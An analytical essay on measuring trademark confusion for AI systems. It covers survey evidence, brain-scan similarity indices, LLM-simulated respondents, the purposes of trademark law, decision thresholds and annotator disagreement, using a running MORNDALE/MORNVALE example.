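US courts have never fixed the percentage of survey respondents who must be confused to show likelihood of confusion. The Seventh Circuit treated about 15 per cent as significant in a 1976 dispute between the maker of BEEFEATER gin and a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. In 1983 the same court held that 7.6 per cent weighed against a finding that YOGOWHIP infringed MIRACLE WHIP. Lawyers often treat 15 per cent or more as support for confusion and anything below 10 per cent as evidence against it. The example's 18 per cent would count as support under this rule of thumb, but its confidence interval extends below 15 per cent.

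A fixed threshold for confusion rates would be hard to defend because percentages from different surveys are not comparable. An 18 per cent result from an Eveready survey with a strict control is stronger evidence than the same figure from a Squirt survey with leading questions. The harm also varies, since confusion about a medicine can do more damage than confusion about coffee. Courts also have other evidence, and may discount a survey that finds confusion between marks that have coexisted for years without trouble.

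A court's decision to admit a survey does not show that the survey was good. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, quoted in *Reflex Media Inc. v. SuccessfulMatch*, courts admit surveys that are relevant and follow accepted principles. Most disputes about method then affect how much weight the survey gets.

### Checking surveys against brain scans

When each side presents a survey that favours it, a judge may have no independent way to tell which is more accurate. In *From scanner to court*, Zhang, Good and colleagues (2023) deliberately wrote biased surveys and tested whether a measure of brain activity could identify the neutral version.

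The study used two reference products, Reese's Peanut Butter Cups and the laundry detergent OxiClean. Each had a set of ten products: the reference, a variant from the same manufacturer, four other real brands and four invented ones. The imagined defendant products were a sweet called Pieces and a cleaner called OxyClear.

The team wrote three surveys about how similar the products looked. In the neutral one, respondents rated similarity from 1 to 7. The pro-plaintiff survey referred to "copycats", and the pro-defendant survey referred to "trademark bullies". Both slanted versions also changed the criteria for similarity and had respondents answer yes or no. As intended, Pieces and OxyClear seemed far more similar to the reference products than any competitor did in the pro-plaintiff survey, but they hardly stood out in the pro-defendant one.

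Separately, 26 people watched a rapid stream of product images in an MRI scanner. They pressed a button whenever an image was upside down, and they did not know the study's purpose. The measurement relied on repetition suppression, the brain's tendency to respond less strongly when it sees the same thing again. If Pieces looks much like Reese's, the brain should respond less strongly to Reese's when it appears right after Pieces.

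Zhang and colleagues measured this in the fusiform gyri, brain areas that help to process objects, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 1. If *r* is the response to Reese's after another image of Reese's, *d* the response after the competitor that suppresses it least, and *x* the response after Pieces, the index for Pieces is in effect

(*d* − *x*) / (*d* − *r*).

With invented values of 1.0 for *d*, 0.6 for *r* and 0.7 for *x*, the index would be 0.75.

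The researchers then calculated the correlation between the index and each survey across the products. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

| Survey | Correlation for candy | Correlation for cleaning products |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Slanted towards the plaintiff | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Slanted towards the defendant | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Only the neutral correlations were statistically significant. In a second round, the team removed the most blatant wording, including "copycats" and "bullies". The index still matched the neutral survey best in both categories, though for candy the neutral survey's advantage over the pro-plaintiff one was less decisive. In all, 870 people each answered one version of the survey.

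The result is promising, but the correlations come from very few products. With ten products, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.50 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.86, and about 0.15 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.71. The published p-values are consistent with ten products in the neutral survey but only eight in each slanted one. If those counts are right, the neutral figures include each reference product paired with itself, which scores 1 on the index by construction and would tend to raise the correlation.

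The neutral survey also had an advantage because it asked for graded ratings, which can follow a graded index more closely than yes-or-no answers can. Correlation also cannot detect a uniform bias, since adding one point to every rating would not change the survey's correlation with the index. According to the paper's disclosure, three of the researchers are named as inventors on a patent application based on the work.

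Even a perfect version of the index would measure only visual similarity. It would miss that MORNVALE and MORNDALE sound alike when a customer orders aloud, and that "vale" and "dale" mean the same thing. It also omits prices, shops and how carefully people buy. Products can also look alike without causing confusion. Reese's Sticks resembles Reese's Peanut Butter Cups because the same company makes both, so a shopper who infers a common source is right.

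Zhang and colleagues accept most of these limits, and say that when two marks become too similar is a normative question for the law. Zhihao Zhang (2023) notes in *One business professor says he has a new idea* that scans also cost more than surveys and are harder to do with large samples. For a developer, the index would be most useful for auditing a few surveys about logos or packaging, but it could not supply confusion labels.

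### Is the average consumer a statistical fact?

Suppose a sound survey finds net confusion of 18 per cent over MORNDALE, but the judge believes a reasonably attentive shopper would notice the difference. If the average consumer is a statistical fact, the judge should defer to the survey unless she can find a flaw in it. But if the average consumer is a legal construct, she may accept all the survey's figures and still find no likelihood of confusion.

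English courts lean towards treating the average consumer as a legal construct. In *Interflora v Marks & Spencer* (2012), a dispute over the use of a flower network's name as a search keyword, the Court of Appeal told judges not to admit survey evidence unless it was likely to be of real value and that value justified the cost. At a debate that Managing IP covered in *How valuable are trade mark surveys?*, the Chicago lawyer Robert Sacoff argued that courts should certainly allow surveys, and suggested that Canada's dislike of them might come from the UK.

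EU law treats likelihood of confusion as partly a question of law and partly a question of fact. According to EUIPO, the law determines which considerations are relevant, such as whether two signs share a meaning, while whether they do is a question of fact. Examples of facts are that "fghryz" means nothing to the Spanish public and that PICASSO is famous as a painter's name. But the law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, since the Court of Justice wrote in *Lloyd* (1999) that the consumer is "deemed" to be so. In the same judgment, the court refused to set a general percentage of public recognition at which a mark becomes highly distinctive. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about egg labels, it had allowed but not required national courts to order a consumer survey when they found a question particularly difficult.

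Dinwoodie and Gangjee (2015), in *The Image of the Consumer in EU Trade Mark Law*, argue that EU trademark law uses a concept of the consumer that varies with what the court is assessing. One policy reason for this kind of construction is that preserving competition may sometimes require the law to tolerate a degree of confusion, as *How Might Trade Mark Law Make Better Use of Psychology* points out. A survey can measure how many shoppers are confused, but not how much confusion the public should accept in return for more competition.

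US writing on surveys starts from a more factual question. Diamond and Franklyn say the pivotal legal question is how consumers are likely to perceive a mark. At the August 2026 conference, Andrew Michaels explained that most federal courts of appeals treat likelihood of confusion as a question of fact, while a minority treat it as a question of law that rests on underlying facts. Michaels thought treating it as law would make results more consistent and let judges end weak cases earlier. Even the factual version involves value judgments, because the standard, as McKenna gave it at the same session, is confusion among a "substantial number of reasonable consumers".

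The strongest argument for treating the average consumer as a fact is that judges may be poor guides to what shoppers think. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, makes this point about reasonableness tests generally. Judges are rarely the audience for the messages they interpret, and without data nobody can tell whether a judge is deliberately departing from public understanding or misjudging it. With data, a judge who departs from it must justify that choice. This seems right for trademarks too. A judge could still accept some confusion to protect competition, but could not deny that the confusion exists.

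### What each view implies for labels

On the factual view, the label for MORNDALE is the share measured in the survey, 18 per cent with an interval of 12 to 24. A system that predicts 17 per cent is nearly right, and a contrary ruling does not change the label. On the construct view, the label is the tribunal's conclusion. The survey is evidence for the system to weigh alongside sales figures and trade channels, so a system could predict the survey result exactly and still give the wrong answer.

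A developer can store survey results and legal conclusions in separate fields, so that the whole dataset isn't tied to one view of how much confusion the law allows. The survey field would include the population, design, control and exact questions, and the legal field would include the jurisdiction. A model could learn to predict the survey result, and an explicit rule or an official could decide whether that level of confusion is too high. If a court later changed what counts as a significant proportion, the developer would not have to repeat the surveys.

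The separation is incomplete, because the law also determines which buyers the survey includes and which features the control may share. It would still be clearer than a single "confusing" label that combines a perception with a policy.

Survey results from litigation are a poor source for the first field. Few opinions discuss a survey, as Beebe's count showed, and a party whose survey goes badly may never present it in court. The results that are presented probably overstate confusion when mark owners commissioned them and understate it when defendants did. A developer who needs reliable consumer labels will have to commission new surveys.

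At 600 respondents a pair, a test set of 100 pairs requires 60,000 interviews. Several pairs could share a control group to reduce this number. Asking each person about many pairs would also save money, but it would undermine the Eveready design because respondents would soon guess the survey's purpose. The budget is best spent on pairs that examiners or judges found difficult.

### Language models as survey respondents

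Simulated respondents are attractive mainly because they cost less than human ones. In this method, which researchers call silicon sampling, a researcher gives a language model a profile, such as a 45-year-old woman who buys coffee every week, and asks it to answer as that person would. No published study appears to have rerun a trademark confusion survey this way and compared the net confusion with the human result.

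The closest work in trademark practice is advice from Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) of the Brattle Group, a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses. *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation* suggests using simulated answers to find ambiguous questions and to decide whether a human survey is worth commissioning. It does not propose using the simulations as evidence. The three warn that nobody yet knows whether models preserve, distort or amplify errors in the human surveys they learned from.

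Evidence from neighbouring areas of law is mixed. Arbel reran three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts, with about 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a fresh session, so the model could not adjust its answers to be consistent across conditions. The models reproduced several patterns that contradict legal textbooks, such as giving social conformity more weight than costs and benefits when judging negligence, as people do. But they exaggerated some effects and compressed others, and were better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. This is a problem for estimating net confusion, which requires measuring the size of an effect.

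*Prompting from the bench* (2025) found less encouraging results when it tested whether models share ordinary speakers' sense of what words mean, which courts often consult when they interpret legal texts. The models' judgments changed with small differences in how the question was asked. Some models' answers correlated with people's, but only for some versions of the question. DeRosia found that human respondents are sensitive to wording too, but there is no reason to expect the same rewording to shift people's and models' answers in the same direction.

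In consumer research, the best results come from questions about products described in words. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) used 57 product surveys with 9,300 human answers. Models did badly when asked directly for a number on a rating scale. The researchers instead let them answer in free text, then converted each answer to a rating by comparing its meaning with a reference statement for each point on the scale. The method reached 90 per cent of human test–retest reliability, the agreement expected if the same survey were repeated with people. This gives some hope for Eveready surveys, which also begin with an open question.

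Consumers' reactions to logos are harder to simulate. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) repeated six well-known marketing experiments using GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini as simulated consumers. Both models reliably recognised visual features, such as whether a logo was round or angular, but no version of the test reproduced more than two of the six human effects. For example, people expect a sofa with a round logo to be more comfortable, but GPT-4o-mini rated the sofa with the angular logo higher, giving better support as the reason. GPT-5.4-mini reproduced this effect correctly. Both are small models, and stronger ones may do better.

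The simulated consumers also agreed too much. When GPT-5.4-mini simulated 35 consumers rating the durability of the sofa with the round logo, all 35 gave it a 7. No version produced even half the spread of human answers, and varying the ages and genders in the profiles did not help. This is a serious defect for confusion surveys, which are meant to detect a confused minority. If 18 per cent of shoppers are confused but the model always answers as the typical shopper would, the simulated result could be close to zero.

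Tsai and Lai could move the average answers closer to the human result by giving the models the original study's theory or its statistics. That remedy isn't available for a new pair of marks, because the survey is meant to find the missing statistic.

A model's brand knowledge could cause another error, because an Eveready survey depends on whether people remember the earlier mark. If a model produces the name MORNVALE more readily than shoppers recall it, too many simulated buyers will name it when they see MORNDALE. The control group corrects for simulated buyers who would name MORNVALE for any coffee, but not for those who name it because the similar name reminds them of a tea that real shoppers have forgotten.

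*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses such errors as the number of real respondents who would give an equally accurate estimate. On 208 questions that appeared only once in a series of US opinion polls, the best simulator was as accurate as a sample of 28 people. On 38 questions that pollsters asked repeatedly, it was as accurate as a sample of 75. A question about a new pair of marks more closely resembles those that appeared only once.

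If that figure of 28 applied to each group in the MORNDALE survey, the standard error of the 18 per cent result would be about 10 percentage points instead of 3. Some of the model's errors might affect both groups equally and cancel in the subtraction. The rest would remain even with 10,000 simulated shoppers instead of 300, because they come from the model and not from the sample size.

For now, simulated respondents are suitable for piloting survey questions and choosing controls, but not for producing test labels. To test whether they could produce labels, a researcher could rerun human surveys that the model cannot have seen in training, show each simulated respondent either the test product or the control but not both, and compare net confusion with the human result for each pair of marks. The pairs should include some with obscure earlier marks and some where people showed almost no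 confusion, because a simulator that merely repeats famous names is most likely to fail on those.

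## Testing outputs against the purpose of the statute

If a survey finds 18 per cent of coffee buyers confused, whether an office should refuse MORNDALE depends on what trademark law is supposed to achieve. Lawyers name three purposes, which can conflict, so a developer who wants to check a system's answers against the law's purpose must first say which one.

### A university's name on a T-shirt

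Scholars most often say that the purpose of trademark law is to lower search costs, the effort shoppers spend finding what they want. The name TOPO CHICO, for example, saves effort for a shopper looking for sparkling water. Beebe and Fromer (2019) point out in their evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Professors Barton Beebe and Jeanne Fromer*, that marks also stand in for qualities people can't judge even after use, as with some medicines. A second purpose is to protect goodwill, the reputation a firm earns through quality. The US Supreme Court called these two the law's "twin goals" in 2023. The third purpose is to leave room for competitors. Frakes and Wasserman describe the registration standards as an attempt to serve the first two goals without restricting competition too much.

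If someone sells bad tea under a copy of the MORNVALE label, all three purposes count against the copy. In *Pennsylvania State University v. Vintage Brand*, the purposes support different outcomes. Vintage Brand prints college-themed clothing to order, including retro Penn State designs, and had no licence from the university. A jury found infringement and, according to The TMCA's *repping your school and how the penn state decision ties in*, awarded $28,000 for 1,269 products that had brought in about $23,000. The judge also issued an injunction, and both sides appealed, as Cofone (2026) reports in *Penn State Trademark Case Heads Back To Court*.

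The statute's aim of protecting goodwill favours the university, because the shirts sell because of its name, but the aim of protecting competition favours Vintage Brand. In a brief to the appeals court, 25 Trademark Law Professors (2026) argue that nobody can show support for a university with a shirt that doesn't refer to it, so whoever controls the name controls the whole market for such shirts. Control of an ordinary mark harms rivals much less, since they can sell the same goods under other names.

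The aim of reducing search costs could support either side. The professors think most fans wear the name to express allegiance and check the neck label or hangtag if they care who made the shirt. But if some buyers choose a shirt because they think the university has approved its quality, an unlicensed shirt misleads them about something that matters to them.

The usual lists of factors don't resolve this. A fan shirt necessarily carries the university's mark and sells to the same people through similar channels, so those factors favour the university even if nobody is wrong about who made the shirt. The judge, Matthew Brann, also saw a problem in that buyers may assume every such shirt needs a licence only because universities have long demanded one. Crowell & Moring's *A House Built on Sand* quotes him as asking, "shouldn't that belief be corrected, not perpetuated?"

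### Confusion that doesn't affect purchases

*Irrelevant Confusion* (Lemley and McKenna, 2009) argues that courts often act on consumer confusion that doesn't affect what people buy. An American court stopped a man from selling "Mutant of Omaha" T-shirts after a survey found that about 10 per cent of people thought the insurer Mutual of Omaha "went along" with them. In another case, a humour magazine lost a lawsuit over a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily". Only 6 per cent of people thought Michelob was selling such a beer, but a majority thought the magazine needed the brewer's permission.

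Lemley and McKenna would have courts presume that confusion matters when buyers are wrong about who made a product or who answers for its quality. For example, a hamburger chain's customers may know that a local franchisee cooks the food, but they rely on the chain to keep it up to standard. If buyers are wrong only about some other link, such as permission or a promotional deal, the mark owner should have to prove that the mistake is likely to affect purchases, as in a false-advertising case. In *A Consumer Decision-Making Theory of Trademark Law*, McKenna (2012) goes further, rejecting lower search costs as the law's purpose and arguing that courts should act only on confusion that is likely to interfere with buyers' decisions.

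The main evidence for this position comes from marketing research. People who learn something bad about a new product under a familiar brand usually keep their opinion of the original product. In one study, an unappealing Sprite dishwashing detergent lowered people's opinion of the Sprite brand in general but not of the drink. In another, poor toothbrushes reduced sales of the same brand's toothpaste, but only slightly. Lemley and McKenna conclude that a firm seldom suffers direct harm when someone else uses its name on unrelated goods.

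This argument does little to help the roaster. Tea and coffee are so closely related that a shopper could think one firm makes both, and Lemley and McKenna would presume that such a mistake matters. Their test is more likely to change the answer for T-shirts, parodies and film titles. To apply it, a developer needs more detailed labels than "confused" or "not confused". They should record how many people think the earlier owner made the product, how many think the owner is responsible for its quality, how many assume only that the owner gave permission, and how many would buy something else if they knew the truth.

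In *The Materiality of Sponsorship Confusion*, Kugler (2017) collected this kind of data for 17 products. He asked people who they thought made each product and whether they thought the maker had another organisation's permission. He then asked those who assumed permission whether they would be less interested in buying the product without it. More than half of those asked said yes for a baseball jersey and a National Football League (NFL) shirt, compared with an average of 41.9 per cent for six souvenirs.

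These answers can change a label. For a shirt showing the St Louis Arch, 7.2 per cent of people thought the Arch's owner made it and another 12.1 per cent assumed the owner had permitted it, a total of 19.3 per cent. If only 41.9 per cent of the second group counts, the total falls to about 12 per cent (7.2 + 0.419 × 12.1), below the 15 per cent that lawyers often treat as significant. The same adjustment lowers the NFL shirt's total from 61 per cent to 42 per cent or more. Kugler used no control group, so all these totals are probably somewhat too high.

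### The case for broad protection

Kugler's results also support mark owners. Among people who assumed a souvenir had a sponsor, 48.2 per cent thought the sponsor was at least partly responsible for its quality, which is the kind of mistake Lemley and McKenna take seriously. 26 per cent said a bad experience with the souvenir would lower their opinion of the sponsor. The marketing studies suggest that fewer would react this way, but people's predictions of their own reactions are still some evidence.

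The Intellectual Property Owners Association (2026), a trade body, filed a brief supporting Penn State on counterfeiting and on dilution, the weakening of a famous mark. It took no position on the infringement verdict, but its account of what buyers want is relevant to infringement too. It argues that buyers don't care who owns the clothing factory, because they rely on the university to choose and monitor the manufacturers. On this view, an unlicensed shirt can mislead even a buyer who knows that universities don't make the clothing themselves. The association also cites global sales of $369.6 billion for licensed goods and services in 2024. That figure measures the money at stake, but not how many buyers would care if a shirt were unlicensed.

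Mark owners can also appeal to fairness. People want a Ford key ring because they own a Ford, so an unrelated seller of key rings with the Ford mark profits from Ford's work. Kugler found that people would pay more for an authorised product when they thought the mark owner ought to control products of that kind. He considers this moral view defensible, but a poor fit with the idea that marks exist to tell buyers about quality.

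A firm may also want to keep its name free for new products. If another company had established BORDEN for ice cream, the milk company Borden might have had to enter that market under a different name. Lemley and McKenna accept this as the only plausible injury to owners when others use their mark on unrelated goods.

### The shrinking supply of marks

Broad protection does newcomers little harm if they can easily find another good name, and courts have often assumed that they can. Beebe and Fromer tested this assumption on US trademark applications from 1982 to 2016. By 2016, firms had claimed 23.5 per cent of the 86,408 most frequently used English words as single-word marks for some product or service. These were mostly common words, accounting for 74 per cent of all word use. Including near matches in spelling raised the share of words affected to 97.1 per cent.

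The last figure overstates the shortage, because a word registered for tractors may still be available for tea, and similar spelling alone doesn't make two marks confusing. But available words also seem scarce within single industries. In clothing, words that matched or resembled a registered mark made up 87.2 per cent of word use. The names applicants choose have also become longer, rising from an average of 1.94 words in 1985 to 2.26 in 2015.

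Depletion makes a wrong refusal more harmful, because the roaster's second choice is likely to be longer or harder to remember than MORNDALE. This doesn't mean the office should register more marks, since MORNDALE, once registered, would limit the choices of the next applicant.

Some registrations block later applicants without helping any buyer. Beebe and Fromer examined a sample of 2017 applications from China that claimed a mark was already in use on clothing, and estimated that 66.9 per cent of such applications included fraudulent evidence of use. Examiners approved most of the fraudulent applications for publication. If nobody sells anything under the earlier mark, refusing a similar one prevents no confusion, even if the refusal is legally correct while the registration stands.

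### From a purpose to a threshold

It is better for a language model to estimate the probability that two marks are confusing, and for an authorized person to decide how serious each kind of mistake would be. If a developer instead told the model to decide in line with the purposes of the Lanham Act, the model would have to guess how to weigh the interests of shoppers against those of newcomers, and nobody could check the weights.

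Let *p* be the probability of confusion, *R* the cost of a wrong refusal and *G* the cost of a wrong registration. A refusal is wrong if the marks are not confusing, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*R*. A registration is wrong if they are, so its expected cost is *pG*. The office should refuse when refusal has the lower expected cost:

(1 − *p*)*R* < *pG*, which means *p* > *R* / (*R* + *G*).

Suppose two officials accept the same forecast of 0.4 for MORNDALE. The first cares most about protecting shoppers and sets *R* at 1 and *G* at 3, which gives a threshold of 0.25. She refuses the mark, because the expected loss is 0.6 from refusal and 1.2 from registration. The second worries most about newcomers and sets *R* at 3 and *G* at 1, which gives a threshold of 0.75. He registers the mark, because the expected loss is 1.8 from refusal and 0.4 from registration. They don't disagree about any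 fact in the file, and further evidence about shoppers would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the forecast below 0.25 or above 0.75.

The same formula can include Lemley and McKenna's argument. If the mistake would affect only a share *m* of confused buyers, the harm from a wrong registration falls from *G* to roughly *mG*. For the first official, setting *m* to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.4. A souvenir with a forecast of 0.35 would then pass, even though its forecast is unchanged.

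The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the type of proceeding. If the office refuses MORNDALE, the roaster can still sell coffee under the name, but he loses advantages such as nationwide priority and a legal presumption that his mark is valid. An injunction would stop him from using the name, so a court may reasonably want a higher probability of confusion than an examiner does. A wrong registration can become harder to undo after five years, because the owner can then make it "incontestable", which limits the grounds for challenging it.

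The rule works only if *p* is a calibrated probability that confusion reaches the level the law forbids. That is different from the 18 per cent of shoppers in the survey, and from the probability that an examiner would refuse the application. US examiners resolve reasonable doubt against the applicant, so their refusals already reflect a view about which mistake is worse. Applying a low threshold to a forecast of those refusals would count that view twice.

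### Paired cases and the people who bear the errors

Changing one feature of a case can also show whether a system responds to the law's purpose. Evaluators should record the change they expect before running the test. For example, one shirt might have "Penn State" across the chest and another only on the neck label. If the law's purpose is to inform buyers about a product's source, the system should give the neck-label shirt a higher probability of confusion, because people look there for the manufacturer. A system that gives both shirts the same probability may have learned only that the names match.

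Some features should change the threshold instead of the forecast. An office might refuse a medicine's name at a lower probability of confusion because confusion over medicines can do more harm. But people also take more care when they buy medicine, which may lower the forecast. The developer should therefore check the threshold and the forecast separately, because lowering both can leave the decision the same.

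Overall accuracy can hide a serious difference between systems. In this invented example, two systems each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 applications:

| System | Wrong refusals | Wrong registrations | Total cost if *R* = 1, *G* = 3 | Total cost if *R* = 3, *G* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 140 | 260 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 260 | 140 |

Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the first official should prefer A and the second B.

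The developer should also check who bears each kind of error. Beebe and Fromer used applicants who filed only once between 1985 and 2016 as a proxy for small businesses. Examiners approved 67.6 per cent of these applicants' applications for publication, compared with 78.9 per cent for other applicants. They refused 14.9 per cent for likelihood of confusion, compared with 12.8 per cent for the others. Small firms may choose riskier names because they have less legal help, so the gap doesn't prove that examiners made more mistakes with them. To find out, a developer could ask a panel of examiners to decide a sample from each group without seeing who applied. The developer can then run a paired test, changing only the applicant's filing history to see whether the system's forecast changes.

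Complaints are a poor guide to errors because they come mostly from applicants and mark owners. A refused applicant knows about the refusal and can appeal, but a shopper who bought the wrong coffee may never notice. Lemley and McKenna call mark owners an imperfect proxy for consumers in court, because owners have reasons to sue that consumers lack. An audit therefore has to sample approved marks as well as refused ones.

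### Who may choose between purposes

One objection is that neither an examiner nor a software vendor has the authority to decide whether shoppers matter more than newcomers. Congress wrote the statute, and courts interpret it. Judge Brann respected that division in the Penn State case. In October 2025 he expressed doubt that trademark law "was intended to be applied in circumstances such as these", but he refused to overturn the verdict. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *'Initial Interest Confusion' Is More of a Vibe Than a Credible Legal Doctrine* reports that he ended by inviting the appeals court to fix several problems in the doctrine. That court heard the case in September 2026, and Law360's *'Bad Middle School Art' Tests Penn State's Counterfeit Bid* reports that the judges seemed sceptical about overturning the verdict. A vendor who built private doubts about the law into a product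 would be claiming more authority than the trial judge did.

Any threshold for refusing a mark implies a judgment about how serious a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong registration. If a system refuses marks whose probability of confusion is above *t*, it treats a wrong registration as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as serious as a wrong refusal. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong refusal counts as nine times as serious. At 0.5, the two errors count equally, so a vendor who leaves the software at that default has taken a position on trademark policy, perhaps without noticing.

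This reply shows that somebody has to choose a threshold, but not that the vendor may do it. The law already constrains the choice. In an opposition, the owner of the earlier mark generally has to show that confusion is more likely than not, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.5. The rule that US examiners resolve reasonable doubt against the applicant supports a lower threshold, though it doesn't specify a number. An office could defend 0.25 as a reading of that rule, but not 0.75. Officials who want a higher threshold because they worry about the supply of names would have to take that concern to Congress or the courts. The vendor should supply the forecast and leave the threshold to the office, which should publish the number and its reasons so that applicants can challenge them.

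## Representing disagreement in labels and scores

Before developers can apply a threshold to a forecast, they must choose what the forecast should match. Suppose an office asks ten examiners whether shoppers would probably confuse MORNDALE coffee with MORNVALE tea, and seven say yes. The developer can record "confusion" and discard the three dissents, or record 70 per cent as a soft label. The better choice depends partly on why the three disagreed.

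### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | An annotator misreads MORNDALE as MORNVALE and treats the names as identical | A second look |
| Missing facts | One annotator imagines coffee on a supermarket shelf, another imagines sacks for restaurants | The full list of goods, or evidence about buyers |
| Different readings of the standard | One annotator thinks 15 per cent of shoppers is enough, another wants a majority | A binding ruling, or an instruction that adopts one reading |
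| A case the law leaves open | Both accept the same facts and the same test, but one gives more weight to the changed letter | Only a decision by somebody with authority |

More training for annotators reduces careless errors and helps them interpret the standard the same way, and more evidence fills in missing facts, but neither would settle the last case. Training can also produce agreement on the wrong answer. If a developer taught all ten examiners to require that a majority of shoppers be confused, they would agree more often while applying a test that the English courts, for example, do not use.

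AI researchers long treated all differences between annotators' labels as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separated errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention, from variation that remains when people give their best judgment. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. Her term suits shoppers well, since a name can confuse one and not another, but it suits examiners less well because the trademark office cannot both register and refuse the same mark.

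Annotator error may explain only a minority of disagreements in labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI responses. Annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to pure error.

### Agreement beyond chance

To measure disagreement, a developer can have two people label the same pairs of marks. The share of pairs on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because two people who answer "no" to nearly everything will agree often, whatever they think of the hard cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

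κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each person kept the same overall rate of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance. In this invented example, two examiners each label 100 contested pairs and 100 ordinary pairs from the register.

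| | Contested pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "confusion" | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first examiner says "confusion" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second examiner says "confusion" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "no confusion" | 45 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

On the ordinary pairs, each examiner says "confusion" 7 times in 100, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 87 pairs in 100 (0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 0.87). The examiners agree on 90, but on only 2 of the 12 that at least one of them flagged.

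A real example is more extreme. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy had law students mark passages in 200 provisions of EU law and then mark 20 of those provisions again. When the students looked for clauses that rank one law above another, two of them matched their own earlier answers 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of −0.05. A student who marked one passage in 20 the first time and a different one the second time would produce these figures.

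Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, a developer should publish the four counts with it and avoid comparing kappas from very different sets of pairs. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two annotators. None of these measures can show why annotators disagree.

### What legal datasets leave out

*I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) reviewed how the creators of legal datasets for machine learning handle conflicting annotations. In every dataset Braun analysed, the creators had removed all traces of disagreement, and they often published little about how they reached the final labels. Annotators had often disagreed. According to van Dijck and colleagues, Braun examined 29 publications and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76, with averages of about 0.68 for two other agreement statistics. Someone who tests a system on such a dataset cannot tell whether a wrong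 answer is absurd or one that a trained lawyer also gave.

Van Dijck's team tried to remove careless errors without removing real disagreement. After more than ten rounds of training, two or three students independently marked each provision. The researchers then told them where they had disagreed, but not what the others had chosen, and let them revise. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.49 to 0.71 for prohibitions, but only from 0.25 to 0.35 for powers, meaning the authority to impose duties on others.

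One of the researchers then acted as arbiter and corrected labels that seemed to misapply the guidelines. Alpha rose to 0.98 for prohibitions and 0.64 for powers. The team doubted that all the corrected labels had been mistakes and thought the arbiter had more likely imposed his own reading. A trademark office could use the same procedure with its panel of examiners but without the arbiter, keeping any disagreement that remains after the second look.

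Having annotators label some files twice would also help. One student's labels for if-then rules had a kappa of −0.08 with her own earlier labels, although she had agreed well with her two colleagues (0.71 and 0.79). Van Dijck and colleagues concluded that several answers were often justifiable. Fatigue could also explain the result, and 20 provisions are too few to rule it out.

The best evidence on missing facts comes from human rights law. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues asked two specialists to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the convention that an applicant had invoked, the specialists highlighted the words that made a violation more or less likely. Across the resulting 76 case-article pairs, the average kappa, calculated word by word, was 0.24, and no pair scored above 0.56. These scores measure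 agreement on which facts mattered, not on who should win.

Agreement was much lower when the court's database had omitted the allegation (average kappa of 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the other pairs). It was also lower for article 6, the right to a fair trial (0.15 compared with 0.26). The specialists said they needed to know whether an allegation was main or subsidiary, and which of the many parts of article 6 the applicant relied on. Better instructions could have supplied both. However, the database tends to omit subsidiary allegations, which may be harder to assess even with full information, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of better instructions.

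The researchers also report that the specialists agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes. This finding is hard to rely on because the paper also describes its coding the opposite way, with higher agreement when their predictions matched. If the reported result is correct, two lawyers can rely on the same facts and draw opposite conclusions, as two examiners might over the single letter that separates MORNDALE from MORNVALE.

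The same study compared the specialists with six models that predicted the outcomes. The words that most influenced the models' predictions matched the first specialist's highlights with a kappa of about 0.12 and the second's with about 0.09. Giving the models the text of the convention articles improved their predictions but hardly changed the overlap with the specialists. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that a system used the facts a lawyer would use.

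### Seven annotators out of ten

Suppose the three examiners who saw no confusion between MORNDALE and MORNVALE had all the facts and still held their view after a second look. Two systems forecast the probability of confusion as 0.95 and 0.70. Log loss is a common way to score them. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a system gave to the recorded answer, so lower is better. If the recorded answer is a soft label, the score is the average over the ten examiners. For a forecast *q*, this is

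−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

| Forecast | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The choice of label reverses the ranking. A system scored against the majority label does best by moving towards complete certainty. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) criticises majority labels because they force models to express false confidence about ambiguous examples. The loss against the soft label is lowest when the system predicts exactly 0.70. For this pair, that minimum is 0.61 nats, the entropy of a 70–30 split (0.88 in the bits used earlier).

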